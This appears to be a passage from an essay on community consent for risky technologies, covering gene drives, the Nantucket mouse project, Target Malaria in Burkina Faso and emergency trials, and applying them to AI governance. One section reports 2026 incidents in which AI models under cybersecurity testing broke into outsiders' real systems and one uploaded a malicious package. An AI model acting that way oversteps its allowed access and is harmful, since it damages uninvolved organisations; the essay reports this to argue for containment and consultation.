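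Applying free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to gene drives would extend the duty to consult beyond the seizure of land to changes in a shared environment. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization already recommends FPIC as good practice with local communities that are not Indigenous. FPIC would also make the duty stricter, because a developer that heard a community's objections and went ahead anyway would not have consent.

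George and colleagues argue that UN bodies have been moving towards free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) for gene drives. In 2017, experts advising the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting nature, wrote that FPIC "might be warranted". In 2018, the treaty's member governments called for consent or "approval and involvement", but only as appropriate and consistent with national law. In 2019, the experts wrote that developers should seek consent for applications that may affect traditional knowledge, livelihoods or the use of land and water, and mentioned assessments involving the whole community. This trend is weaker than it looks, because the 2017 and 2019 texts are expert advice, and the phrase about the whole community describes how people usually carry out assessments without requiring it. George and colleagues acknowledge that countries would have to write FPIC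 into national law before anyone could enforce it. Indigenous organisations take part in the treaty talks as observers, according to *A Culturally Grounded Method for Dialogue Between Indigenous Peoples and Researchers*.

George and colleagues want developers to go further and share power with communities from the start. Communities would help choose the problem, design the research and collect the data, and researchers would tell them about the alternatives, including doing nothing. Developers may fear losing control, but George and colleagues expect fewer sudden withdrawals of consent, because people will have raised their worries along the way. They also warn that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) has a poor record. In some land deals, companies and governments held "good faith" talks in which communities had no power to refuse, then used the talks to make the deal look legitimate.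 Researchers who work only through existing leaders can also turn those leaders into gatekeepers who decide what everyone else hears.

### What to do when communities disagree

The argument against giving each resident a veto also applies to giving each community one. Suppose a gene drive would reach 50 communities and each is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.95^50, or about 8%. For a 50% chance that all agree, each community would have to be about 98.6% likely to agree.

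Real communities influence one another, which makes unanimity more likely than this. If all 50 always gave the same answer, the chance would be 95%. But communities that differ in religion, language or exposure to malaria are unlikely to agree so consistently, and a gene drive that spreads widely would reach many such communities. The National Academies committee expected consensus to become harder as researchers involved more diverse groups.

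Other rules allow a decision despite some refusals, but different rules may lead to different decisions. Suppose each of the 50 communities has 1,000 voters. Ten are release sites, where 35% of voters are in favour, and forty are in the monitoring area, where 70% are in favour.

| Rule | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: a majority in every community | 40 of 50 communities | Refused |
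| Simple majority of all voters | 31,500 of 50,000 (63%) | Approved |
| Weighted: each release-site vote counts three times | 38,500 of 70,000 (55%) | Approved |
| Weighted: each release-site vote counts ten times | 63,000 of 140,000 (45%) | Refused |
| Nested: a majority overall and in each release site | 63% overall, but 35% in the release sites | Refused |

A simple majority vote lets people who live further away outvote those who would host the release. Something like this happened in November 2016, when the Florida Keys voted on the proposed mosquito release. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* (Najjar, Normandin and colleagues, 2018) reports that a slight majority of the county voted in favour, while 65% of voters in Key Haven, the suburb chosen for the trial, voted against.

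Weighting votes by exposure seems fairer, but somebody has to choose the weights. In the example, the result changes once a release-site vote counts for more than about 5.3 ordinary votes, and no scientific measurement can show whether five or six is the right number. A developer who knew how people were likely to vote could choose the weight that gave the result it wanted.

Under a nested rule, the host communities and the wider region decide separately and both must agree, which avoids this problem. This fits the workshop's division between release sites and monitoring areas. One host can block a release on its own land but not the whole project, because the researchers can look for another host. This is probably the best of these rules for sterile males. With a gene drive, mosquitoes could still spread from a village that agreed to one that refused, so the regional decision matters more.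 That decision should require more than a bare majority, and it has to include every country the drive is likely to reach.

A country's refusal may not keep an organism out either. Najjar and colleagues describe how Australia tested a lethal virus on Wardang Island as a way to control invasive rabbits. In 1995 the virus escaped to the mainland, possibly carried by flies, and spread across the continent before the authorities had decided to release it there. New Zealand rejected an application to import the virus in 1996, but the next year a group of farmers smuggled it in. The virus did not contain a gene drive, but Najjar and colleagues consider this kind of biological control the closest precedent for one.

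### Mice Against Ticks

The best-documented attempt to ask people early concerns a proposal to genetically modify mice on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts with some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. Ticks often pick up the Lyme bacterium by biting infected white-footed mice, and later pass it to people. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed giving the mice a gene for an antibody that would stop them from infecting ticks. Their offspring would inherit the protection. The team currently plans to release enough modified mice that most of an island's later mice would descend from them, without using a gene drive.

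*Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project began. In December 2015 the team held a workshop at MIT with ecologists, doctors, regulators and island representatives to decide whether the idea was good enough to take to residents. The following June it presented its options to about 30 people at a Nantucket Board of Health meeting. In July it met health officials from the six towns of Martha's Vineyard, and then about 100 residents and visitors in a library there. The team began its experiments only after these meetings.

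The researchers asked people whether they liked the idea and which designs they preferred. The mice could resist the Lyme bacterium, ticks, or both. Their new DNA could come entirely from white-footed mice or include genes from other species, which would speed up development. The team could release many mice or, if an unproven method worked, far fewer carrying a "daisy drive", a gene drive designed to stay local. It had already ruled out a self-propagating drive, which would probably have spread to the mainland.

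In an informal show of hands, people strongly preferred mice that resisted both Lyme disease and ticks. Conversations after the meetings suggested that a smaller majority wanted the mice to contain only white-footed mouse DNA, which ruled out a CRISPR-based local drive. The team accepted this, although it slowed the work and meant releasing far more mice. The researchers thought this preference came partly from the mistaken idea that DNA never moves between distant species. They told audiences that a quarter of the cow genome came from snakes, but said that the decision still belonged to the islanders. Graziadei reported in *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* that Esvelt was still committed to the islanders' choice in October 2024.

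This is good evidence that the consultation had some power, because the developers adopted a design that was worse for them. It is much weaker evidence of what the islands as a whole wanted. Najjar and colleagues call the choice of DNA a "majority community preference", but the team never took even a show of hands on it. Only about 130 people attended the two public meetings, and some of them were visitors. Both accounts also come from members of the project.

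After further town meetings, the Board of Health on each island appointed a steering committee to govern the project. Najjar and colleagues report that each committee included a vocal sceptic, whose job was to make sure the researchers heard and answered people's concerns. The scientists were supposed to advise and do the technical work but leave the decisions to the community. Residents also raised possible ecological effects that the researchers had not thought of.

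A committee can guide the research, but Nantucket's voters are likely to decide whether to release the altered mice. The chairman of the island's Board of Health said it would not be fair for the board to make that decision, according to MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme*. According to the article, the question will probably go to Town Meeting, where residents vote directly on local matters. Summer visitors, who increase the islands' populations about tenfold, can speak at the project's meetings but cannot vote unless they become permanent residents. They can also catch Lyme disease on the islands, so even a vote excludes some of the people affected.

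Consent is harder to get on Martha's Vineyard than on Nantucket, which is a single town, because the Vineyard has six towns that govern themselves separately and mice can cross between them. If each town were 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one refused. Buchthal and colleagues did not say how the towns would settle a disagreement.

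The team plans to hold its first field trial elsewhere, on one or more private, mostly uninhabited islands. The trial would compare releasing resistant mice, releasing the same number of ordinary mice, and releasing none. According to MIT Media Lab's *Mice Against Ticks*, the communities will help choose the antibodies, the trial islands and the independent monitors, and then decide whether to volunteer their own islands. If something went wrong on an island, the team could in principle trap the modified mice and bring back wild ones.

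By late 2024 the team had presented its work on Nantucket ten times. CBS News' *Scientists focus on genetically engineering mice to cut Lyme disease transmission* showed residents asking whether there would be more mice and whether it was wise to tinker with the base of the food chain. The island's best-known Lyme doctor supported the project but wanted evidence that it would not harm hawks. Esvelt said the team would "walk away" if the community refused after a successful trial.

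Nobody has tested that promise, because the islands have not yet had to decide on a release. Buchthal, Chory and colleagues reported in February that they could now engineer white-footed mice (*Non-invasive ovulation tracking enables genetic engineering in wild rodents*, 2026). *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention* (2026) describes mice that inherit strong resistance to Lyme infection, but these are laboratory house mice. The release was still a proposal in June, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* (2026).

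The project shows that developers can ask people before building anything and then change the design in response, but not that this would work in most places. The islands have well-educated residents, a tradition of local democracy and a disease that has affected about 15% of Nantucket's population. Even there, the project has not yet come to a vote after ten years of meetings.

### Who counts as affected by an AI model

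An AI model has no release site, so a developer cannot start with the people who live nearby. The second EFIC community is a better guide because it is defined by who is likely to be harmed. For a model that is good at breaking into computers, that community would include hospital patients, customers of power companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Many of these groups already have associations that could choose representatives.

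The National Academies committee's objection to defining a community by its identified risks applies here too. The developer usually knows most about its model, so it would have a large part in listing the risks and therefore in deciding who counts as affected. A developer that worried only about cyberattacks would consult hospitals but miss people the model might harm in other ways, such as mentally ill users to whom it gives bad advice. An outside body should list the affected groups, and people should be able to argue that they belong on the list. No list will be complete, which is one reason to also ask a sample of the general public, as in proposals for a global citizens' assembly.

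A nested rule could work for some AI decisions. A hospital association could refuse to let a developer test a model on its members' systems, much as a village can refuse to host a gene drive release. But the association could not keep the model's effects out of hospitals once criminals had access to the model. A wider body, probably a public authority, would need to decide whether to release the model, and would have to give reasons if it overruled the groups most at risk.

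### Asking before training, internal use or release

The National Academies committee warned about asking people either too late or too early. Late in a project, their answer may no longer matter, or they may be able to say only yes or no. Early on, nobody can say with confidence what the technology will do or whom it will affect. A project to use a gene drive to remove invasive mice from islands faced the difficulty of asking early. George and colleagues, who took part in some of its activities, report that it had consulted various stakeholders but not the communities that a release might affect, partly because it had not yet chosen any islands.

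An AI developer has at least three natural times to ask: before training a model, before using it inside the company, and before releasing it to the public. Before training, people can still influence what the developer builds. They might want it to leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data, or to agree in advance which test results would stop the project. But nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so general approval at this stage would mean little. The Nantucket meetings suggest that the developer could instead ask people to choose between designs and set conditions, and leave the decision on release for later.

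Just before public release, people can learn much more, since the developer has test results to show them. But they have less influence, because the company has already paid for the model and may have promised it to investors, and its competitors may be about to release their own. A refusal might keep the model from customers, but the company could still use it internally.

Events in 2026 showed that a model can harm people other than its users and those its users affect, which makes waiting until release harder to defend. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model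 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that a Google model had done the same to three companies. Testing exposed these outsiders, whether or not the model was already on sale, so a developer that consulted people only about public release would have asked too late to protect them. The rabbit virus on Wardang Island had also reached outsiders during testing.

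The developer should seek a separate agreement before internal use, including the first tests with real tools. By then it can describe some of the model's abilities, and most outsiders have not yet been exposed. The agreement should mainly cover containment: what the model can connect to, who checks the connections, and how quickly the developer will warn anyone whose systems the model enters. The earlier discussion of design and the later decision on release would still be needed. Thizy and colleagues similarly expected researchers to seek agreement several times during a project.

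Nobody could have asked for consent from the companies that the models broke into, because nobody knew in advance which companies they would be. But a standing panel of hospitals, utilities and software maintainers could have represented organisations like them. Before the tests began, its members could have asked how the developer knew the test machines were offline, and refused to agree until an independent engineer had checked.

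## How a village agreed to a mosquito release in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria planned Africa's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Bana, a farming village in western Burkina Faso. The mosquitoes were sterile males that carried no gene drive, and the researchers wanted to learn how long they survive and how far they fly. The release would not reduce malaria, so the villagers would need some other reason to agree. Target Malaria also had to work out who belonged to the community, who could speak for it and when to ask for consent.

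Bana has about 130 family compounds. *Motivations and expectations driving community participation in entomological research projects* (Barry, Toé and colleagues, 2020) gives an estimate of 982 residents for 2012. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* (Yao, Millogo and colleagues, 2022) cites a local census of 759 in 2014. The Bobo founded the village and are the largest group, and Mossi and Fulani families settled there later. A project could easily have got agreement from a few Bobo leaders without learning what the other residents thought.

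### Learning how the village decides

Scientists from a national health research institute, Target Malaria's partner in Burkina Faso, began collecting mosquitoes in Bana in 2012. Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, who worked on the project, describe in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (2021) how its engagement team studied the village before asking residents for anything. The team interviewed 35 people in the local language, Dioula, including leaders, women, young people and villagers who worked elsewhere. It also held 15 focus groups of eight to twelve people, some for minority ethnic groups or young people. The team wanted to know how Bana usually makes decisions that concern everyone and which leaders people regard as legitimate.

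The team and the villagers then spent more than six months designing a procedure for this decision, according to Barbosa, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021) in *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit*. One difficulty was how to record the result, because people in Bana value the spoken word but the researchers needed evidence that others could check. After long discussions, they settled on a signed form.

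Under the procedure, the village as a whole would decide on the release, and each household would decide whether researchers could come in to collect mosquitoes. Barry and colleagues report that two households refused from the start, mainly because someone in the household was allergic to insecticide. No resident asked for an individual right to refuse the release. Pare Toe and colleagues conclude that in Bana the group's decision took precedence over individual ones.

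Explaining the release was harder, partly because residents had no word for "gene", as Scientific American's *A Revolutionary Genetic Experiment is Planned for a West African Village* reported in 2017. The team and the villagers agreed on a shared glossary, a method that Wanyama, Dicko and colleagues (2021) describe. The team also showed poster-sized pictures at meetings. When villagers asked for more variety, Target Malaria brought in a theatre company to perform a play about the project. The project also trained 43 young villagers to collect mosquitoes, and they passed on what they learned. The researchers had already released and recaptured ordinary mosquitoes in Bana, so people had seen most of what would happen.

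To choose representatives, the team drew up a list from its interviews, checked it with each group in the village, including the minorities, and presented it at an open meeting for confirmation. The four representatives who signed for Bana were the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council. All four already held office, so the long process ended up selecting existing leaders. The villagers may have wanted this, since the women, young people and minorities whom the project asked said they accepted these representatives. But it would have been awkward for them to tell the project's staff that they did not trust the chief.

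Most of the four-page form was an information sheet about the mosquitoes, the purpose of the release and the people responsible. The signature sheet summarised the study in a few sentences and stated that the representatives were expressing the community's decision. This was roughly what the 2021 workshop later defined as community agreement.

### The audit before the decision

Before asking for signatures, Target Malaria checked whether the village was ready to decide. It had few models to follow. Jim Lavery, an ethicist who had worked with the project, told Scientific American that researchers could count phone calls and people at meetings, but could not tell from those numbers how well the engagement had worked.

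The project wrote a checklist of 49 criteria under eight themes: identifying the people affected, information, consultation, negotiation, complaints, monitoring, feedback, and management. Some criteria concerned the project's own conduct, such as whether villagers knew how to complain. Others required that villagers be able to explain in their own words that the mosquitoes were modified and the males sterile, how the release would work, and that it would not protect them from malaria. The project's ethics advisory committee reviewed the checklist and these targets for villagers' understanding.

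Three people carried out the audit in September 2017: Target Malaria's global engagement manager, a member of its engagement team in Mali, and an outside expert. They watched meetings, read records, and interviewed staff and residents. For each criterion that the project had not fully met, they classed the gap as minor or major and recommended how to close it. The outside expert's independence was limited because the engagement team introduced the auditors to the people they interviewed, and the project's auditor from Mali translated from Dioula.

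The auditors found that people in Bana generally understood the essentials, but that understanding was weaker at Souroukoudingan, a second field site, and at regional and national level. They also found gaps in the project's analysis of how power relations might affect the decision. The project extended its information work, and a follow-up check confirmed that this had helped. It asked Bana's representatives for a formal decision only after that check, to make sure the decision would be informed. Because the audit could delay the signatures, staff had a reason to find out what people had misunderstood, whereas a later check would have given them a reason not to look.

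### From the signatures to the release

The representatives signed in 2018, and the National Biosafety Agency authorised the release that August. Two Burkinabe organisations that had taken part in the project's discussions with civil society then launched a petition against it. They feared harm to the environment and sorting errors that would let out females, which bite. Yao and colleagues report that the sorting was more than 99.5% accurate, so up to about 74 of the 14,850 mosquitoes released could have been female.

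*Operationalizing stakeholder engagement for gene drive research in malaria elimination in Africa* (Pare Toe, Dicko and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project went back to Bana and asked whether the objections changed the village's decision. The project followed the same procedure as before, and the representatives signed a new form. It also helped the village set up a monitoring committee that had to include women, young people, residents of different parts of the village and at least one person who could read and write. The committee watched the release and the recapture work, then answered questions at a village meeting. The two organisations left the discussion group after the release. The project says they left because it had announced the exact date only a few days ahead.

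On the afternoon of 1 July 2019, the researchers released caged male mosquitoes in the centre of Bana. About 6,400 of the males were modified, and the rest were their unmodified brothers, released for comparison. Yao and colleagues recaptured 527 of the marked males over the next three weeks. They caught no modified male after the eleventh day and none more than about 500 metres from the release point. They tested 1,090 mosquitoes over the following seven months and found no trace of the modification. The modified mosquitoes had apparently stayed within the village that agreed to the release.

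### What the household surveys show

The project surveyed households in 2014, early in its engagement work, and again about four months before the release. Interviewers asked the same 77 open-ended questions in Dioula each time and coded the answers. The share of people who thought male mosquitoes transmit malaria fell from 78% of 179 respondents to 10% of 149, and the share who thought fatty food transmits it fell from about 35% to 1%. Residents had clearly learned a lot about malaria in five years, though not necessarily all of it from the project.

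The 2019 survey also asked about the release itself.

| Answer in 2019 | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could describe the release protocol | 76 of 126 | 60% |
| Thought the modified mosquito was not dangerous | 138 of 148 | 93% |
| Agreed to the research in the village | 143 of 148 | 97% |

Pare Toe and colleagues give the first result as 56%, which does not match their count. A count of 76 out of 136 would give 56%, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. They do not explain why the total for this question is so much lower than for the other two. If none of the people missing from that total could describe the protocol, the share who could falls to about half.

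Only 76 people could describe the release protocol, so at least 67 of the 143 who agreed to the release had not shown that they understood it. The project notes that the remaining respondents did know the mosquitoes were genetically modified. This falls short of the project's own target, under which villagers should also be able to explain how the release would work. The published counts do not show how many people knew that the release would not protect them from malaria.

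The interviewers usually spoke to the head of the household, normally its oldest member, and to a spouse or adult child only if the head was away. So daughters-in-law, younger sons and others without authority at home had less chance to answer. The project reports that the women, young people and minorities who did answer held much the same opinions as everyone else, but the survey cannot show what the people it missed would have said.

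High agreement is also weak evidence that the engagement worked, because people elsewhere have agreed to mosquito releases with hardly any engagement. *Successful introgression of wMel Wolbachia into Aedes aegypti populations* reports surveys in Fiji, Kiribati and Vanuatu before releases of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*. Only about 30% of people had heard of the programme, but 96% to 98% approved once interviewers had explained it. Months of engagement raised awareness but barely changed approval. In western Kenya, 81% of households would allow a release of mosquitoes that cannot transmit malaria, though only 54% had heard of such methods, according to *Willingness to accept and participate in a Microsporidia MB-based mosquito release strategy*. The people of Bana might have agreed just as readily in 2014, and the engagement did more to inform them than to increase the number who agreed.

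A single question about agreement can also miss people's worries. In a 2025 survey of household heads in Mali, 88% were positive about using modified mosquitoes against malaria, while 48% had concerns about them (*Awareness, Risk Perceptions and Acceptability of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes for Malaria Control*). People with a high school education were about three times as likely to see a risk as people with no schooling. Learning more does not always increase support, so a developer that tests whether people understand has to accept that it may lose support.

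### Why people took part

Barry and colleagues interviewed 85 residents of Bana and held three focus groups between October 2017 and January 2018, before any modified mosquitoes reached the village. They found five main reasons for taking part in the research: protection from mosquitoes, a future without malaria, new knowledge and skills, money, and prestige for the village. On prestige, one leader expected people all over the world to wonder where Bana was.

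Protection was the most important reason, and it was based partly on a misunderstanding. The researchers sprayed bedrooms with insecticide to collect and count the mosquitoes that fell. Residents liked the spraying because it got rid of mosquitoes, and they kept seeing it as a health benefit even though staff repeatedly told them it was not meant to control mosquitoes. One elder told Scientific American that malaria had declined since the work began. Someone who believes this has a good reason to stay on good terms with the researchers, regardless of what they plan to release next.

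Money may have influenced the answers too. Target Malaria paid people who collected mosquitoes or let researchers use their homes. It called the payments compensation for their time, not a salary, but some residents used a Dioula word that means gain or profit. Nearly every household took part in the research in some way, so many of the household heads in the 2019 survey had probably received money from the organisation whose release they were judging. Wanting paid work is a good reason to welcome a project, but it makes it harder to tell whether people had considered the release on its merits and whether they felt they could refuse it without losing the work.

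Barry and colleagues recognised that residents knew Target Malaria was sponsoring the interviews and might say what it wanted to hear. They reply that the interviewer, Nourou Barry, had no part in the main mosquito research and lived in Bana for three months, which built trust and probably reduced the bias. This is a reasonable precaution, but he also co-wrote the project's account of its engagement work. Residents often repeated the scientists' own phrases, such as "noble research". They may have been sincere, but an interviewer from outside the project would have been better placed to find out.

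### What critics heard in Bana

In October 2018, after the representatives had signed, Moloo visited the area with a leading campaigner against the project. Residents of Bana turned them away, and young men in Souroukoudingan threatened to burn their car. The mayor's office later arranged interviews with Bana's leaders, who asked whether the visitors had gone through Target Malaria first. The village chief and the customary chief both told Moloo they expected the release to reduce malaria.

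This is the most troubling evidence about the decision, because a chief had signed the form on the village's behalf. By the audit's standard, people could not make an informed decision without knowing that the release would not control malaria. The chiefs may have been thinking of the project's long-term aim, or the translation may have changed the question. But if the chiefs did misunderstand, the audit and the information sheet had failed on the point that mattered most to residents, who stood to gain nothing from the release in the short term.

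Moloo also met farmers on the edge of the village who knew little about the project. One said that the modified males bit other mosquitoes and made them sterile. None had seen a consent form, which is unsurprising because only four villagers had to sign one. An adviser to the mayor said he had urged the project to send small teams to outlying homes. He also said some residents avoided interviews because they feared losing the little they earned from the project. Moloo spoke to only a few people and could not choose them freely, so these interviews do not show how common such views were. But they are consistent with the project's own survey a few months later, in which 50 of 126 people could not describe the protocol.

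ETC Group (2018), which campaigns against gene drives, went further, arguing that the work "in no way meets" the UN's 2018 call for consent or "approval and involvement". Bana's procedure arguably did amount to "approval and involvement". The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025) later alleged that the project had used intimidation and false promises. The experience of Moloo's group shows that some residents did not want outsiders asking questions, but it does not show that the project had told them to behave this way.

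Project staff had told leaders in Nasso, a village about five kilometres away, that the release would not affect them. Moloo doubted this because people travel between the villages all the time. The results favour the project on this point, as the researchers later found modified males only within about 500 metres of the release point. Beisel and Ganle (2019) note in *The Release of Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* that mosquitoes can travel further in cars and trucks. This would matter more for a gene drive than for sterile males.

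Target Malaria's main defence is that it meant its audit as quality control, not as proof that the village's decision was ethical. The research ethics committee and the biosafety agency were responsible for protecting the community, and the villagers also confirmed their agreement to the agency during its own public consultation. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that a project which both informs people and asks for their agreement might seem tempted to hide risks or exaggerate benefits. They reply that the project has to do this work itself to build trust and become answerable to the village. Pare Toe and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody outside the project had evaluated its engagement work.

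### What an AI developer could use

An AI developer could copy the practice of testing what people understand before asking them to decide. Suppose a company wants a panel of hospital and utility managers to decide whether it should release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Each member would first explain what the model can do, how a criminal might use it, and whether the company could undo the release. If too many got this wrong, the company would have to postpone the decision and explain it again.

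The project in Bana listed what villagers had to understand but published no minimum share who had to understand it, so outsiders can't tell whether 60% was a pass. An AI developer should set that minimum beforehand. The test should also cover the claim people would most like to believe, which in Bana was that the mosquitoes would reduce malaria. For an AI model, it might be that the company has already shown the model to be safe. A poor result should delay the decision, but nobody should lose their vote because of it. Otherwise a developer could exclude its critics by writing a hard test.

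The test would also be harder to write for AI. A sterile male mosquito does a few predictable things before it dies, so most of the project's questions had correct answers. A developer does not fully know what a new model will do. The company would have to know which risks it had measured and which it was guessing at, and people would have to understand the difference.

The developer could also agree on the decision procedure in advance, as Target Malaria did. Before anyone knows the model's test results, the developer and the people affected would settle who decides, what majority they need and what happens after a refusal. This would keep the developer from picking a voting rule to suit itself. If new objections appeared, as they did with the petition in Burkina Faso, everyone would already know how to reopen the question.

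Other parts of the procedure depended on Bana's small size. The project could invite the whole village to one meeting and send interviewers to every compound. Residents knew the people who signed on their behalf and could complain to them in person. Even so, engagement took up about 23% of the project's budget in Burkina Faso between 2016 and 2020, and Barbosa and colleagues consider the method hard to scale up. If each of 50 communities needed six months to agree on a procedure, one team working with them in turn would need 25 years.

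Surveys are easier to scale up than meetings. *Large-scale releases and establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports surveys of randomly chosen households in three Colombian cities. Each survey had only 336 to 404 respondents, and approval of a release ranged from 80% to 97%. A random sample of about 1,070 people can show what share of a country understands a proposal, give or take three percentage points. But a survey cannot get a country of 50 million to accept four strangers as its representatives, so a developer would have to rely on elected bodies, associations that already speak for their members, or people chosen by lot.

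Target Malaria explained the release, asked for agreement and checked the result itself. It is probably right that the people responsible for a project should explain it and answer for it in person, but an AI developer should not also check the result. An outside body could question people in their own language, without the developer's staff present, and publish the results before the decision.

People asked to agree to a small first step should also know what it is meant to lead to. In 2017, Target Malaria's staff were telling villagers about DNA and modified mosquitoes but not yet about gene drives, although releasing sterile males was meant to be a step toward them. Staff said that gene drives were years away and hard to explain, and that they did not want to raise false hopes. Those reasons are understandable, but a villager might reasonably have refused the sterile males because of the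 gene drives planned to follow. Likewise, a hospital that lets a developer test a model on its computers should know beforehand whether the developer plans to use the results to justify a public release.

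## How emergency trials consult the public

Target Malaria could send interviewers to every compound in Bana, whereas an American trauma centre may serve more than a million people, and researchers cannot know in advance which of them will arrive unconscious. The EFIC rule still requires researchers to consult the community, but it does not specify how many people they must ask or how. *Variation of community consultation and public disclosure* notes that each IRB therefore decides what is adequate.

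### One trial from plan to approval

Doctors in the United States often sedate critically ill patients with ketamine or etomidate before inserting a breathing tube. A trial at six US hospitals compared the two drugs in 2,365 patients between 2022 and 2025. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's consultation in unusual detail. Doctors already used both drugs routinely, so the trial added little risk, and FDA guidance suggests that less consultation may be enough in such cases.

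Planning began in 2020 with two "community engagement studios", one for patients and community members and one for clinicians. A studio is a two-hour session in which researchers pay 8 to 12 people with relevant experience to advise them. Patients and relatives told the researchers to use social media instead of television and radio, and to work through local clinics and support groups. The coordinating centre and the IRB then drew up a list of consultation activities, and each hospital had to complete at least four of them.

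To reach both the local population and the people most likely to need a breathing tube, the hospitals invited more than 200 groups, including faith groups, first responders, and support groups for people with lung disease or stroke. In all, 789 patients and relatives answered a survey in hospital waiting rooms, 156 people came to nine town hall meetings, and 82 took part in nine more studios. About 96% of those surveyed agreed that the trial was important.

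People at the town halls wanted researchers to tell patients promptly that they had been enrolled in the trial. Participants in a studio for Black residents said researchers had to earn trust because of past misconduct towards Black communities. The researchers rewrote documents for patients, changed how they described the trial, and trained their staff differently. Lewis and colleagues mention no change to the treatments or to the plan to enrol patients without consent. They also did not count the changes, so it is unclear how many came from the public rather than from IRBs or colleagues.

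Each hospital then reported to the IRB. For a larger trial, which tests clotting proteins in badly bleeding patients, Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues wrote a report of about 30 pages for each hospital (*Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial*, 2024). The reports covered survey results, every written comment, and the questions and opinions that people voiced at online meetings.

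Tisherman (2018) points out in *Defining “Community” and “Consultation” for Emergency Research* that the IRB can ask for changes to the consultation as well as to the trial, and that no rule sets how much public support is enough. In the clotting trial, the IRB approved all 52 hospitals that had finished consulting, although only 60.6% of survey respondents said they would want to be in the trial.

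### What each method costs and finds

Lewis and colleagues published staff hours and hourly pay, which allow a cost comparison of three methods within one trial. Staff time cost about $21 for each waiting-room survey, about $240 for each person at a town hall, and about $360 for each studio participant. These figures leave out the coordinating centre's work, and staff estimated their hours from memory.

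The table lists other methods. The telephone figures come from *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019), which collected the surveys, covering 42,448 people, that researchers had filed with FDA by October 2017. *Public Deliberation as a Novel Method for an Exception From Informed Consent* describes the deliberative sessions, in which people learned about a proposed trial before discussing it.

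| Method | People taking part | What researchers learn | Cost | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-room survey | 789 | Short answers | About $21 each | 92% agreed with enrolment without consent or were indifferent |
| Town hall | 156 | Questions and worries | About $240 each | Broad support, not counted |
| Engagement studio | 82 | Detailed advice on one part of the trial | About $360 each | Mostly positive, not counted |
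| Random telephone survey | About 14,000, many trials | Scripted answers from a chosen area | High, according to Tisherman | 70% for themselves, 81% for their community |
| Social media and online survey | 17,206 | Short answers and comments | Four full-time staff for the whole trial | 61% for themselves, 88% for their community |
| Deliberative session | 102 | Choices between consent options | Not reported | 86% accepted EFIC in some form |

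Town halls are the traditional method, but they often work poorly. The meetings in the sedative trial drew an average of 17 people. Tisherman, who helped run a network of emergency trials, found that researchers did better when they went to the regular meetings of existing groups, such as church groups or Rotary clubs. Focus groups of people who had survived a similar emergency gave excellent feedback. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu et al., 2018) describes the use of four focus groups for a trial at the Mayo Clinic.

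Social media reaches far more people but engages few of them. Stephens and colleagues' advertisements reached 11.8 million people, but only about one in 690 of them completed any part of the survey. At the median hospital, people opened the main web page 2,936 times but the page explaining exception from informed consent (EFIC) only nine times.

Henry Wang, an emergency medicine researcher interviewed in *Ethical Challenges with EFIC Studies* (Kusterbeck, 2026), defends digital methods. A public meeting may attract a handful of people and produce one or two questions. Wang's team used commercial survey panels to collect 200 responses per community in 5 to 28 days. Across 6,630 responses, the respondents differed only slightly from the local population in the census. This is an advantage over a poorly attended meeting, but a trial's patients often do not resemble the local population.

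### Whether the right people answer

Tisherman led a trial of cooling patients to 10–15°C when their hearts stop after a gunshot or stab wound, to give surgeons time to stop the bleeding. Most people with such wounds are young Black men, who are hard to reach through ordinary meetings. In Pittsburgh, the city's Commission on Human Relations and a university advisory board on minority health saw the possible benefit but worried that the researchers would fail to reach the people at risk. The team responded with a random telephone survey in the areas where its injury records showed the highest risk of injury, and put questionnaires in the trauma clinic. About 70% of respondents were willing to take part or have a relative take part.

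Most trials have done less well at reaching likely patients. In the surveys that Feldman and colleagues collected, 16.7% of US respondents were Black, compared with 29.3% of the patients whom US EFIC trials later enrolled. Men made up 42.9% of respondents but 65.6% of patients. Groups with more men or more Black respondents also approved less often. Each 10-point rise in the share of Black respondents went with about 30% lower odds of approving EFIC in principle. This group-level pattern cannot show what any individual thought, but it suggests that the surveys overstated approval among the people most likely to become patients. Feldman and colleagues suggest weighting the answers to match likely patients instead of the general population.

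A trial of seizure treatment for children had the same problem. Johnson, Riches and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the efficacy of community consultation*, found that 61% of people surveyed beforehand were White, compared with 29% of the children enrolled. The hospitals did not know the race of 28% of the children. Among people whose race was known, the gap is smaller but still large, at 63% against 41%.

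### How the question changes the answer

Feldman and colleagues sorted survey questions into four kinds. In the table, "not opposed" includes people who approved, were neutral, were unsure or gave no answer.

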